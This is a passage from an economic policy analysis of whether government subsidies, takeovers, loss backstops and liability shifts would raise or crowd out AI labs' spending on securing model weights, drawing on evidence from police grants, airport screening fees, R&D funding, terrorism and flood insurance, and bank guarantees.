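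Police grants seem to add to local spending rather than replace it partly because cities are short of cash. Mello's 2024 study found that funded officers increased police numbers more in counties with higher poverty. In the 2009 round, police numbers rose only slightly in the winning cities but fell sharply in the losing ones, so the grants mostly prevented cuts. An auditor who compared a winning city only with its own previous year would have seen almost no growth, and might well have concluded that the city had used the grant to replace its own spending.

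### Whether the ban on replacing local money held

Another possible reason is that federal law forbade cities from replacing local money with federal money, as the theory predicts they would. The 1994 crime law required COPS grants to add to local funds.

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General audited grants between 1996 and 1998 and found signs that 60 of 147 grantees, or 41 percent, had used federal money to replace local funding. Some had budgeted for fewer local positions after receiving a grant.

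The COPS Office replied that the audited departments were not a representative sample. Of the 149 sites audited, officials had referred 103 to the inspector general because they already suspected problems. The objection is fair, so 41 percent is probably too high for the program as a whole.

COPS disputed every supplanting finding on what it called its problem grantees. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reviewed the correspondence and found that COPS had originally disagreed with only 11 percent of the supplanting findings. Most of the later disagreements came after the grantees had fixed the problem. The department then hired a mediator to review a sample of 40 disputed findings of all kinds. The Inspector General's office later testified that, in the vast majority of these, either the mediator found a violation or COPS conceded one.

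The auditors could only catch supplanting that showed up in a budget, so they would have missed a city that quietly dropped a plan to hire. Statistical comparisons detect that kind of displacement because they use other cities to estimate what would have happened without the grant. This may be why there was sizable displacement despite the ban. The ban may also have prevented a lot of displacement, but there is no COPS program without a ban to compare it with.

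Grants for technology and civilian staff had worse results. They were meant to save officers' time, and departments had to show that the saved hours went to community policing. Of 67 such grantees, 52 either could not show this or had no system for tracking it.

Mello notes that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in 2001 and 2006 that the grants replaced local spending instead of expanding police forces, and that doubts about the program's effectiveness were one reason Congress cut it to almost nothing between 2005 and 2008. The COPS Office's *Post Award Fact Sheet* (2024) still prohibits cities from replacing local funds with grant money and requires them to put up at least 25 percent in cash unless they are in severe fiscal distress.

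### When government takes over the whole job

Until 2001, US airlines paid for passenger and baggage screening, and mostly hired security companies to do it. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). In February 2002, the TSA took responsibility for screening at every commercial airport except five in a pilot program.

A change in the law ended the airlines' own role in screening, so there is no displacement rate to estimate, but the sizes of the two budgets can be compared. GAO's *Aviation Fees* (2005) estimated that airlines spent $448 million on screening in 2000. For fiscal 2004, Congress gave TSA more than $3.1 billion for screening. Losing all of the airlines' earlier spending would have offset only about a seventh of that public money. Similarly, in the earlier worked example, the lab withdrew its whole $450 million but a large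 program still raised total security. The airlines would presumably have had to spend more after the attacks, though, so their spending in 2000 understates what the takeover saved them.

Congress tried to keep airlines paying for screening by letting TSA charge them a fee, capped in total at what they had paid in 2000. Each airline owed a fixed sum based on its past spending, so in principle it had nothing to gain by skimping on security later. But setting the fee required establishing what the airlines had spent.

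In August 2001, while GAO was studying who should run airport screening, the airlines' trade association put the industry's security costs at nearly $1 billion a year. Delta's chief executive gave Congress about the same figure eight days after the September 11 attacks. TSA therefore expected that screening alone had cost about $750 million. In 2002 it asked the airlines to itemize their costs, and the airlines, which knew the answer would set their fee, reported $319 million.

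The trade association said its $1 billion estimate had covered every kind of security, and called it a set of "best guesses". The first point is partly convincing, since screening is only one part of airline security. But the government had planned around the higher number. The Washington Times (2004) quoted a White House budget spokesman as saying that every federal budget since the takeover had counted on $750 million a year.

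Congress then asked GAO to work out the true figure. GAO and its contractors collected billing records from nine screening companies, interviewed 12 airlines and gathered data from 59 airports.

| Screening cost in 2000 | Airlines reported ($m) | GAO estimated ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Screening contractors or airline staff | 293 | 334 |
| Charges passed on by airports | 5 | 80 |
| Airlines' internal costs | 21 | 34 |
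| Total | 319 | 448 |

More than half of the $129 million gap came from airport charges, mostly for police officers stationed at checkpoints. GAO estimated that airlines had paid $66 million for these officers, but the airlines had reported $1.5 million. The airlines said that the information wasn't readily available and that they were still paying for the officers. Billing varied widely among airports. Dallas Fort Worth charged airlines the full cost of checkpoint policing, while Los Angeles charged them nothing.

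GAO's answer was also an estimate, with a margin of $23 million either way. Five years had passed, and the airlines' accounts had never separated screening costs from other costs. The largest screening company provided more than 7,000 invoices, but the set was too incomplete to use. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the TSA Collection of Aviation Security Service Fees* (2006) also found serious problems with the accuracy of the airlines' figures.

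TSA raised the fee to match GAO's estimate, and the airlines sued. The D.C. Circuit (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington, sent the matter back because GAO had included the cost of screening people who weren't flying. TSA's consultant removed that cost and arrived at $420 million, while the airlines' consultant arrived at $305 million.

Nobody had counted how many people went through checkpoints in 2000, and the two consultants disagreed about the number. The airlines relied on a Transportation Department figure of 1.8 billion, more than twice TSA's estimate. There were about 527 million passengers that year, so a higher total meant that passengers accounted for a smaller share of the cost and the airlines owed a smaller fee. But the 1.8 billion figure had come from the industry. In *Southwest Airlines Co. v. Transportation Security Administration* (2011), the D.C. Circuit observed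 that before the attacks airlines had a reason to estimate high, hoping that government would share the cost or ease its demands. "Shaky numbers in, shaky numbers out," the court wrote, and it upheld the $420 million figure. One of the three judges dissented, arguing that TSA had never explained why it ignored another agency's figure.

The fee eroded during the legal dispute. According to the Federal Register (2014), TSA collected an average of $373 million a year from 2004 to 2013. Nobody paid the share of airlines that closed, and airlines that had started up since 2000 paid nothing because TSA never used its power to reallocate the fee by market share. Congress repealed the fee from October 2014 and restructured the charge on passengers to raise more money.

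### Research money that replaced private spending, and research money that attracted it

Economists have studied public funding of company research for much longer than public funding of security, but they don't agree on whether research funding crowds out companies' own spending. A review by Toole and co-authors (1999) covered 35 years of studies and called the findings ambivalent overall.

*The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten, 2000) examines the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which federal agencies fund commercial research at small companies. Companies that do more research win more grants, so a simple comparison would make the grants look effective whether or not they were. To correct for this, Wallsten jointly estimated how research activity affects the chance of winning a grant and how winning affects research. After that correction,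 the grants displaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar and had no effect on employment. The companies were young, technology-intensive and publicly traded. Publicly traded companies can also fund good projects by selling shares, so the result may not hold for small companies in general.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found the opposite in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, first circulated in 2019. When government-financed research in an industry rose by 10 percent, privately financed research rose by roughly 5 percent. They used data on industries across the rich countries of the OECD and on individual French companies. Governments may fund industries that are already growing, so the researchers relied on changes in defense research budgets, which depend heavily on wars and politics.

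The effect can be large in dollars. If companies in an industry spend $5 of their own on research for every public dollar, a result of that size means about $2.50 of extra private research for each extra public dollar. Other estimates are lower. ITIF (2020), published by a think tank that argues for more federal research funding, cites an OECD study in which a dollar given to companies produced $1.70 of research in total, and puts most other findings at 10 to 30 cents of extra private research per public dollar.

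Much of the difference probably comes from what the money paid for. An article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* points out that an agency that picks the most commercially promising proposals will tend to fund projects that companies would have financed themselves. The program then looks successful because the funded projects produce plenty of products, but those products would have existed anyway. Defense ministries mostly buy research for military use, such as work on jet engines and radar. Companies have little reason to pay for that research themselves, so there is less private spending to replace. When the contract ends, the company still has the laboratory and the engineers, which makes its next civilian project cheaper.

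A much older study, Levy and Terleckyj's *Effects of Government R&D on Private R&D Investment and Productivity* (1983), found a similar contrast within a single data set. Each dollar of research the US government contracted out to industry brought in about 27 cents of private research. When the government reimbursed contractors for research as part of their overhead, private research spending apparently fell. The contracts paid for specific work the government wanted, while the reimbursements helped pay for work companies were already choosing to do. The study used national totals, so it is hard to tell cause from coincidence, but the results fit the idea that public money displaces the most private spending when it pays for what the recipient would have bought anyway.

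The studies also measure different things. Wallsten measured the effect on the company that won the grant, while an industry-level study also includes how other companies respond. For example, a rival may start its own research to keep up or to compete for the next contract. A program could therefore displace some of the winner's own research spending and still raise private research across the industry.

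### What carries over to AI labs

Suppose a lab that spends $450 million a year on security gets a $100 million subsidy for the same kind of security. Its total security spending would rise by $30 million to $90 million if it responded like the cities in the COPS studies, and would not rise at all if it responded like the companies Wallsten studied.

For ordinary security spending, labs are probably more like Wallsten's companies than like cities receiving police grants. They are businesses with a lot of investor money, and they could spend any dollar they save on chips. Poorer cities kept more of the grant money in policing, which suggests that richer recipients cut more of their own spending when they get a grant. Labs might still behave like cities, because a security team can resemble a police department that never gets the budget it asks for. Money paid directly into that team's budget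 might stay there for a few years.

A government takeover of lab security would probably displace a smaller share of private spending than the takeover of airport screening did, at least while the lab still owned the model. Airlines lost little by letting federal staff run the checkpoints, but a lab's weights are a valuable secret, so a lab that let government guards and engineers near them would still want its own people to monitor who accessed them.

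Displacement would be much harder to detect among AI labs. Mello could estimate it for police departments because some 3,500 cities had applied for grants and missed the cutoff. There are only a few frontier labs, their budgets change enormously from year to year, and a government worried about theft would probably want to help all of them at once, so no statistical method would recover what each would have spent without help. An agency would have to look at the labs' books. Even for police departments, which are public bodies with published budgets, the Justice Department argued about compliance for years.

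Lab security is also harder to count than police officers because it overlaps with ordinary engineering. Measuring it is more like tracing the hours that COPS technology grants were supposed to save, which most of the audited departments couldn't do.

The airline fee suggests asking labs about past security spending before tying payments or obligations to it. Labs now have some reason to report high figures, because a large security budget reassures customers and supports a request for help, but they would have a reason to report low ones once money or obligations depended on the answer. A baseline would be most credible if auditors recorded it before labs knew how it would be used, applying a common definition of security spending. It would also need updating, because a sum fixed at one year's spending would soon be trivial next to labs' budgets, and labs founded later would owe nothing,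 as happened with airlines that entered the market after 2000.

The research results apply less directly to security. A successful research project gives a company something to sell and often makes the next project more attractive, while successful security only preserves what the company already had. The finding that defense contracts raise private research is therefore weak evidence that security grants would raise private security spending.

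The contrast between buying something new and reimbursing an ordinary expense probably does transfer to AI labs. Commissioning a tamper-resistant module for storing weights resembles a defense contract, while covering a share of a lab's general security costs resembles the overhead payments. An agency that asked labs to compete for security grants would also face the selection problem from the small-business program, since the lab with the most convincing plan may well have already decided to carry it out.

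## What happens when government covers the losses

A government backstop reduces a lab's losses when its security fails but, unlike a subsidy, doesn't make security cheaper, so the lab gains less from each dollar it spends on security.

### What a free promise does to the lab's spending

In the earlier worked example, a lab that would lose $10 billion in a breach spends $450 million a year on security and has a 5 percent chance of a breach. If the government promises to bear 75 percent of that loss at no charge, the lab stands to lose only $2.5 billion. Then avL (what the lab's first dollar of security saves it) falls from 100 to 25, and its square root falls from 10 to 5. The lab cuts its security spending to $200 million, and the chance of a breach doubles to 10 percent.

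Government cover reduces the lab's combined security spending and expected loss from $950 million a year to $450 million. But the government should expect to pay out $750 million a year to give the lab that $500 million gain. The other $250 million is waste, because the extra breaches cost more than the security that would have prevented them. People outside the lab bear $80 billion of harm in a breach, and their expected loss rises from $4 billion a year to $8 billion.

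When the government paid for the lab's ordinary security directly, the worst outcome was that the lab kept the money and the chance of a breach stayed at 5 percent. A government backstop for the lab's losses can leave everyone else less safe than if the government had done nothing.

| Share of the lab's loss that government covers | Lab's own spending ($m) | Chance of a breach | Government's expected payout ($m a year) |
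|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 450 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 304 | 7.1% | 354 |
| 75% | 200 | 10.0% | 750 |
| 90% | 108 | 15.8% | 1,423 |
| 99% | 0 | 50.0% | 4,950 |

Most of the increase in breach risk comes as coverage nears 100 percent. Covering half the loss adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of a breach, while raising coverage from 90 to 99 percent adds 34. This is why private insurers make customers pay a deductible (the first part of any loss) or a fixed share of every claim.

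Charging the lab for cover helps only if the price depends on how secure the lab is. If the government charges a flat $750 million a year for its 75 percent cover, the lab pays the same however secure it is, and still spends $200 million on security. If the government instead charges what it expects to pay out given the lab's current security, each improvement lowers the premium. The lab then faces the whole $10 billion loss again, partly through the premium, so it spends $450 million on security and pays a premium of $375 million. But the government has to measure the lab's security to set that price.

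The calculation assumes that the government reimburses the lab. If the government instead compensates outside victims whom the lab was never going to pay, the lab would still lose $10 billion in a breach and have the same incentive to avoid one.

### What existing programs charge

The United States already covers losses from terrorism and floods, and used to cover losses from nuclear accidents. In each case, it either has struggled to set a price that reflects the risk or has not tried to.

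Before September 11, 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging extra. After the attacks, most stopped covering it or charged very high prices. Chicago's O'Hare airport had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Insurers now offered it only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, who can turn it down. The Treasury pays part of the insurers' losses after an attack.

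Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther (2010), in *Corporate Demand for Insurance*, describe how the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) split losses at the time. Each insurer first paid a deductible, which from 2007 was 20 percent of the relevant premiums it had collected the year before. Above that, the government paid 85 percent and the insurer 15 percent, up to a limit of $100 billion. Insurers paid nothing in advance for this coverage. After an attack, the government could recover some of its money by charging every commercial policyholder in the country, so a careless insurer would pay no more than a careful one.

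Congress meant TRIA to last three years and has since renewed it four times, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026). On December 8, 2026, the House passed a Senate bill to extend the program from the end of 2027 to 2034 and sent it to the president for signature (Hemenway, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*, 2026). The program is hard to end partly because private cover now depends on it. When TRIA lapsed briefly in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed in advance took effect automatically and terrorism cover became effectively unavailable nationwide, according to Senator Crapo's office in *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*.

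The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of nuclear plants to buy private liability insurance, and the government promised to cover claims beyond it for an essentially flat fee. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that insurers and operators had made it clear the industry would not be viable without such a promise. In 1975, Congress changed the law so that all operators together would pay for losses above the private insurance, and the federal indemnity was eventually phased out. Trout attributes this to concern about charity hazard, which is moral hazard caused by expecting a bailout or disaster relief that nobody has paid for. But operators pay into the shared coverage only after an accident, so a well-run plant saves no money in the meantime.

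Charity hazard was also the reason for federal flood insurance. A government will help flooded families whether or not they bought insurance, and if people know this, fewer of them will buy it. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma. Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968 to escape it, according to the Cato Institute's *National Flood Insurance Program*. The program insures homes directly and charges premiums, but for most of its history it has set them by broad flood zones, as Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021) describe, so a homeowner could pay the same as a neighbor whose house was much more likely to flood.

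| Program | Who pays for a large loss | Does the price reflect risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism (TRIA, 2007 terms) | Insurers up to a deductible, then government 85% and insurers 15% | No. The federal share is free in advance |
| Nuclear, original form | Private insurers, then government | Not for the government's share, which had a flat fee |
| Nuclear, after the reform | Private insurers, then all operators together | Not for the shared layer, which operators pay for after an accident |
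| Flood | The federal program, from premiums and borrowing | Roughly, by flood zone |

Governments may charge too little for cover even when they estimate risk as well as private insurers do, because they also want it to be affordable and widely held. A backstop for AI labs would probably face the same pressure to underprice, since its supporters would be trying to help an industry they considered vital.

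The usual argument against charging for TRIA is that businesses would drop their cover. Using data on 1,808 large clients of the insurance broker Marsh, Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found that a 10 percent rise in price reduced the amount of terrorism cover that firms bought by only about 2.4 percent. American firms were then paying between a third and a half of what similar German firms paid. If the same relationship held for much larger price changes, tripling the American price would cut cover by about 23 percent. That is a long extrapolation, and the estimate describes firms that already had insurance, so it could miss some that would cancel altogether. Even so, it suggests that the government could have charged something without destroying the market.

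### Evidence that guarantees make companies careless

Michel-Kerjan and Raschky also looked for moral hazard under TRIA by comparing how insurers spread their risks in terrorism cover, which has free federal support, and in ordinary property cover, which doesn't. An insurer with much of its exposure in a single client could lose heavily from one event, so it should charge that client more. In the 2010 paper, insurers did this for property cover but not for terrorism cover. *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2011) concluded that insurers were much less diversified in terrorism cover, and called this "tentative evidence" of moral hazard.

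They were right to be cautious. The 2010 paper offers a second explanation, which is that TRIA obliges insurers to offer terrorism cover to every commercial property customer, so they have less freedom to spread their risks. That analysis also used only 421 policies from 15 insurers. The insurers seem to have become less careful, but the study doesn't show that companies with terrorism insurance guarded their buildings any less. (It compares two kinds of insurance within the United States, although Trout cites it as a comparison between countries.) For AI labs, the corresponding worry is that an insurer with a federal backstop would stop checking its clients' security.

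German savings banks provide much better evidence. Until 2001, the state guaranteed their debts. Commercial banks complained of unfair competition, the European Union took the matter to court, and in July 2001 the guarantees were ordered to end. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) followed 452 of these banks and about 88,000 of their business borrowers from 1996 to 2006.

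This is a good test because a legal dispute removed the guarantee in a fairly calm period. Governments usually guarantee banks in the middle of a crisis, when it is hard to separate the effect of the guarantee from that of the crisis.

The savings banks dropped their riskiest borrowers. Gropp and colleagues measured each borrower's financial health with a Z-score, which is calculated from a company's accounts and is higher for safer companies. The average borrower's score rose by 7.7 percent, and the average loan shrank by 17.5 percent. The remaining borrowers paid interest rates 0.88 percentage points higher, although they were safer. The changes were larger at banks that had gained more from the guarantee, and they did not appear in a control group of German banks that never had it.

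The banks began to change even though much of their debt was still protected. Debts from before July 2001 kept their guarantee, and the savings banks could go on issuing guaranteed debt until 2005, as long as it matured by the end of 2015. But investors demanded higher interest on the savings banks' bonds around the time of the announcement, while yields on the control group's bonds did not change. So the guarantee probably encouraged risk partly by giving lenders less reason to care what the banks did. Similarly, if investors thought the government would rescue a lab after a breach, they would have less reason to ask about its security.

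In theory, a guarantee could either increase or reduce risk, as Gropp and colleagues acknowledge. A guaranteed bank can borrow cheaply, which makes it more profitable, so its owners have more to lose if it fails. Christa Hainz studied the larger Landesbanken, which lost the same guarantee. According to an abstract published by the German economic research institute ZEW, their funding costs rose and their franchise value fell, so they did have less to lose afterwards.

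This second effect depends on shareholders losing the company when it fails. They would still have a strong reason to prevent a breach if the government promised to protect the lab's customers but let shareholders lose everything, but not if it promised to keep the lab in business.

By contrast, the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods' *The impact of state guarantees on banks' risk-taking* (2006) reports that protected banks did not take more risk, but their competitors did. Gropp and colleagues' result deserves more weight on the protected banks, because they observed the same banks before and after a change the banks had not chosen. The result for competitors is still worth taking seriously. A lab that everyone expected the government to rescue could raise money more cheaply than its rivals, and the rivals might take more risks to keep up.

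### Evidence that people stay careful anyway

The evidence from floods is more mixed. Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, studied American households from 2000 to 2011. After people received federal disaster grants, the average amount of flood insurance they bought the following year fell by $4,000 to $5,000. That drop was larger than the average grant of $2,984, but only 3 percent of the average policy.

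Places with more insurance need less aid, so a simple comparison of the two would be misleading. An earlier version of the study, *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?* (2013), explains one way around this problem. American presidents tend to be more generous with disaster aid in election years and in closely contested areas. Elections shouldn't affect demand for flood insurance except through the aid, so the researchers used this politically driven aid to isolate the effect of aid on insurance. In Florida, the only state that version covered, insurance coverage fell most where grants were largest and rose where they were smallest, perhaps because a small check showed people how little the government would pay.

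The number of households with insurance did not fall. Kousky and colleagues think this is probably because people who receive aid have to buy a policy. Low-interest disaster loans, which people have to pay back, had no systematic effect on insurance.

Other studies disagree about whether aid reduces the number of insurance policies. Wharton's *Characteristics of Insurance Purchasers* (2017) reports that households that had received federal disaster assistance were less likely to carry insurance. *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* found that counties where the government paid out had 5.2 percent more flood policies the next year. But a payout usually follows a flood, which also gives people a reason to buy insurance, so the aid could still have discouraged some purchases.

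All of these studies measure what happens after people receive aid, whereas charity hazard is about what people do because they expect aid. Kousky and colleagues point out that researchers can rarely observe such expectations on a large scale.

Buying less insurance is also different from taking less care. In *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets*, Hudson, Botzen and colleagues (2017) applied four statistical models to surveys from Germany and the United States to test whether people with disaster insurance did less to protect their homes. They found no moral hazard. A one-time survey could miss a harmful effect of insurance, because careful people may be more likely both to buy insurance and to protect their homes. But *Investigating moral hazard and property-level flood resilience measures*, a later German study that used repeated surveys, also found no overall sign of moral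 hazard.

This is good evidence that insurance doesn't automatically make people careless, but it probably applies less to labs. The Wharton brief found that households buy flood insurance for peace of mind and that those who value being well prepared are more likely to have it. Insurance also can't replace everything a family loses in a flood. A company deciding whether to spend another $100 million on security is more like a bank deciding whether to make a risky loan. In both cases, professionals decide under pressure from competitors, and most of what is at stake is money.

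### Whether labs already expect a rescue

If labs already expect the government to rescue them, a backstop should be compared with that expected rescue rather than with no help at all. Trout argues that a government can't credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or to ignore the victims of a major disaster.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI systems and would presumably benefit if more labs had to buy it, but the company did not fund the article. The article is about whether insurance can reduce harm from AI even though it causes moral hazard. An insurer can inspect the customer, refuse to cover bad practices and charge less for good ones. If companies were too careless before they had insurance, these measures may prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes.

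Trout thinks AI companies are too careless, partly because of charity hazard. Charity hazard requires a disaster large enough to make the government step in and an industry the government considers too important to lose. Trout thinks advanced AI clearly meets the first condition and is moving toward the second, as administrations of both parties increasingly treat the industry as critical to national security and the economy.

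The government can rescue a lab without bailing it out, by paying to contain the damage, helping the victims, or giving the lab favorable loans and contracts so that it recovers faster. In each case, the lab avoids a cost that it would otherwise have faced or should have paid. Trout briefly examined the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that this kind of charity was quite limited, although the companies responsible did rely on government emergency services.

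Trout's main counterargument is that a disaster could turn the government against the industry. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, public and regulatory backlash slowed the nuclear industry's growth and hurt its profits. A lab that expects to be punished has less reason to expect a rescue, and Trout considers the two expectations incompatible to some extent.

Government rescue and stricter government control seem fairly compatible. After September 11, the US government gave airlines financial help and took over their security screening. After the 2008 financial crisis, it rescued banks and then regulated them more strictly. A public backlash after a security breach would also affect every lab, including the careful ones, so the lab that caused it would suffer only part of the harm. If a foreign state has stolen a model, the public may be angrier with that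 state than with the lab.

The effect of an expected rescue also depends on what labs fear. Trout describes research by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric on companies that could go bankrupt. Such a company may take a great deal of care if its main worry is a ruinous accident, but it takes too little if its main worry is falling behind competitors. Trout thinks many AI startups worry mainly about falling behind, because they spend money quickly and need to keep growing to satisfy investors. If so, a backstop might do less harm than the worked example implies, because the fear of a breach was never producing much security.

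### How a backstop can bring in private insurance

Trout also argues that an explicit backstop can reduce charity hazard, because private insurers become willing to take on some of the risk once they know the government will cover the rest. This seems to have happened with terrorism insurance. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found that the share of large firms with terrorism cover rose from 23 percent in the second quarter of 2003, soon after TRIA began, to 60 percent by 2006. Some of that growth might have happened anyway as the shock of the attacks wore off, but cover disappeared when TRIA lapsed in 2014, which suggests that the backstop was necessary.

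Requiring labs to buy private insurance could help, as a version of the worked example shows. Suppose a lab expects a free rescue to cover $7.5 billion of its $10 billion loss, so it spends $200 million on security and has a 10 percent chance of a breach. The government then requires the lab to insure the first $5 billion of loss privately and promises to cover only the remaining $5 billion. If the insurer's price closely tracks the lab's security, the lab in effect bears half the loss, so it spends $304 million and the chance of a breach falls to 7.1 percent. That is still higher than the 5 percent chance with no rescue, but ruling out a rescue may not be realistic.

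This only works if the insurer checks the lab's security and the lab believes the government won't pay for the part of a loss it was supposed to insure. The TRIA evidence gives some reason to doubt that insurers will be careful when the government covers most of a large loss. About 40 percent of the firms in the data still had no terrorism insurance, and Michel-Kerjan and colleagues suggest that some may have been counting on a federal rescue, although the data can't confirm this.

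Trout therefore wants insurance to be mandatory, but only for catastrophic risks. Trout favors a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Labs that owned their insurer would pay for each other's mistakes, and so would have a reason to insist on good security.

### Making labs cover each other's losses

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a lab causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other labs, rather than the government, should have to cover the rest. Each lab's share would depend on how risky it was, according to a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

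Suppose a theft from one lab causes $80 billion of harm to outsiders, and the courts hold that lab responsible for all of it. The lab can pay only $30 billion, so the other labs owe the remaining $50 billion, and one with a 40 percent share owes $20 billion. If the chance of such a theft is 5 percent a year, the lab with the 40 percent share faces an expected cost of $1 billion a year from its rival's poor security. It would have good reason to spend money checking the rival's defenses and demanding improvements.

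Friedman's main safeguard against moral hazard is that the other labs would pay only once the responsible lab had nothing left, so its owners' losses would work like a very large deductible. Friedman also points out that limited wealth already creates a kind of moral hazard. A lab that can pay only $30 billion has no financial reason to worry about the next $50 billion of harm. The proposal would shift that loss from the victims to other labs, which are better able to do something about it.

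Friedman would consider exceptions for a lab that was too valuable to let fail, for instance because it was close to a major safety breakthrough or because a foreign competitor might acquire its assets. But most frontier labs could make a case like that, and if they expected it to be accepted, the safeguard would be much weaker. Friedman suggests treating the other labs' payments as loans that the responsible lab must repay, which would help.

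The formula also seems a poor fit for security. Computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure how big a lab is, so a lab could not lower its share by guarding its weights better. Adding each lab's security level to the formula would fix this, if someone could verify that level.

Since 1975, American nuclear operators have been under something close to Friedman's plan, in which they must share the cost of each other's largest accidents. Trout notes that they did not set up a mutual insurer or an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They then created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, and a mutual insurer that requires its customers to belong to the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout thinks paying premiums in advance made a difference. Operators may also have needed to see a serious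 accident before they took the risk seriously. Either way, requiring labs to share costs only after a disaster may not be enough to make them watch each other.

Labs would also have to let competitors examine their defenses, which could expose secrets. An independent inspector, like the nuclear institute, would be safer.

### Whether insurance can cover stolen weights

The United States has no federal backstop designed for cyberattacks. The closest is TRIA, which Congress designed for physical terrorism. Hermann writes in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* that a key question is whether the program could realistically cover catastrophic cyberterrorism. Hermann hoped the 2026 renewal would prompt a broader debate about how attacks qualify under TRIA, but described the House bill as largely similar in structure to the 2019 version.

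Even if TRIA clearly covered cyberterrorism, it would fit the theft of model weights badly, because a spy wants to copy the files unnoticed rather than cause visible damage as a terrorist does. TRIA also reimburses insurers, so it can only help with losses that insurers already cover.

Insuring the weights themselves is difficult because money can't undo a theft. If a factory burns down, the insurer pays for a new one and the owner is roughly back where it started. After a theft, the lab still has its weights, but so does someone else. The lab's loss is the business it loses to a competitor that has its technology. That loss is hard to estimate and may take years to appear. The lab might not even discover the theft, and so would never make a claim.

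Insurers could cover some smaller costs, such as investigating a breach, replacing compromised systems and revenue lost while the lab was offline, but governments want better security for other reasons.

Most of the harm would fall on people who are not parties to the lab's insurance. Liability insurance could pay them only if a court first held the lab responsible. Victims would have to connect an attack to a model that someone stole years earlier and may have since modified. Also, the most likely thieves are foreign states, and nuclear law, for example, treats attacks by an enemy state as a special case.

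Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, well below the $90 billion of total harm in the worked example. Insurers usually cope with uncertainty by covering many customers whose losses are unrelated, but there are only a few frontier labs, and a single flaw in equipment they all use could expose several of them at once.

Insurance that covered only the lab's own $10 billion loss would not fix underinvestment, even if the insurer priced it perfectly. The lab would spend $450 million, the same as without insurance and well short of the $1,450 million best for society. To get the lab to spend more, the policy would have to cover harm to other people. If the lab were liable for $20 billion of that harm and had to insure that liability at a price that tracked its security, it would spend about $816 million, the same as the earlier lab that gave some weight to other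 people's losses. The chance of a breach would fall to 2.9 percent.

Nearly all of that improvement comes from making the lab liable and from charging it less when its security is better. The insurer would help most by inspecting the lab before a breach, and a government could pay for inspections without promising to cover anyone's losses.

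## Who is blamed and who is liable after a breach

A lab has less reason to prevent a breach if it expects the government to be held responsible. The government could take over some of the lab's legal liability, which is what courts would make the lab pay. It could take on the regulatory fault, an official finding that someone broke a security rule. It could also draw the public blame, which drives away a lab's customers, investors and supporters in Congress.

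Suppose the $10 billion private loss in the worked example has four parts. Lawsuits cost the lab $2 billion, regulators' penalties and restrictions cost $500 million, and customers who blame the lab take away $2.5 billion of business. The other $5 billion is business lost to a competitor that now has the lab's technology, which the lab would lose even if no one blamed it for the breach.

| What the lab expects to shift to government | Loss it still faces ($bn) | Lab's own spending ($m) | Chance of a breach |
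|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 450 | 5.0% |
| Regulatory fault | 9.5 | 437 | 5.1% |
| Legal liability | 8 | 397 | 5.6% |
| Public blame | 7.5 | 383 | 5.8% |
| All of these | 5 | 304 | 7.1% |

The breakdown is invented, and a real lab's proportions could be very different. But in this example, shifting everything has the same effect on security as a free government promise to cover half the loss, without requiring a vote in Congress.

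### What public money changes in court

A victim who sues a lab for negligence has to show that the lab owed a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that the failure caused the harm. A subsidy doesn't change these requirements, and it might help the victim, because a lab that had received $300 million for security could hardly argue that it could not afford better protection.

A lab's liability changes much more if the government runs the security. If federal guards let the thief in, the lab can argue that it wasn't at fault because it didn't control them. If an agency wrote the specifications for a secure site and the lab followed them, the lab might also be able to use a defense that military contractors have. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved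 reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. The court added the last condition because contractors would otherwise have a reason to keep quiet about risks.

The Federal Tort Claims Act would often prevent victims from suing the government instead of the lab, because it bars claims over officials' policy judgments, and decisions about how much protection to provide would often count as policy judgments. Victims would therefore bear some of the losses for which the lab was no longer liable, and neither the lab nor the agency would have a financial reason to prevent that harm.

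Congress limited airlines' liability more directly after the September 11 attacks. Within two weeks, it capped what the airlines could owe at the amount of their insurance and set up a fund for victims. Families who took money from the fund gave up the right to sue the airlines. About 97 percent of the families of those killed took the money, and the fund paid out roughly $7 billion from taxpayers.

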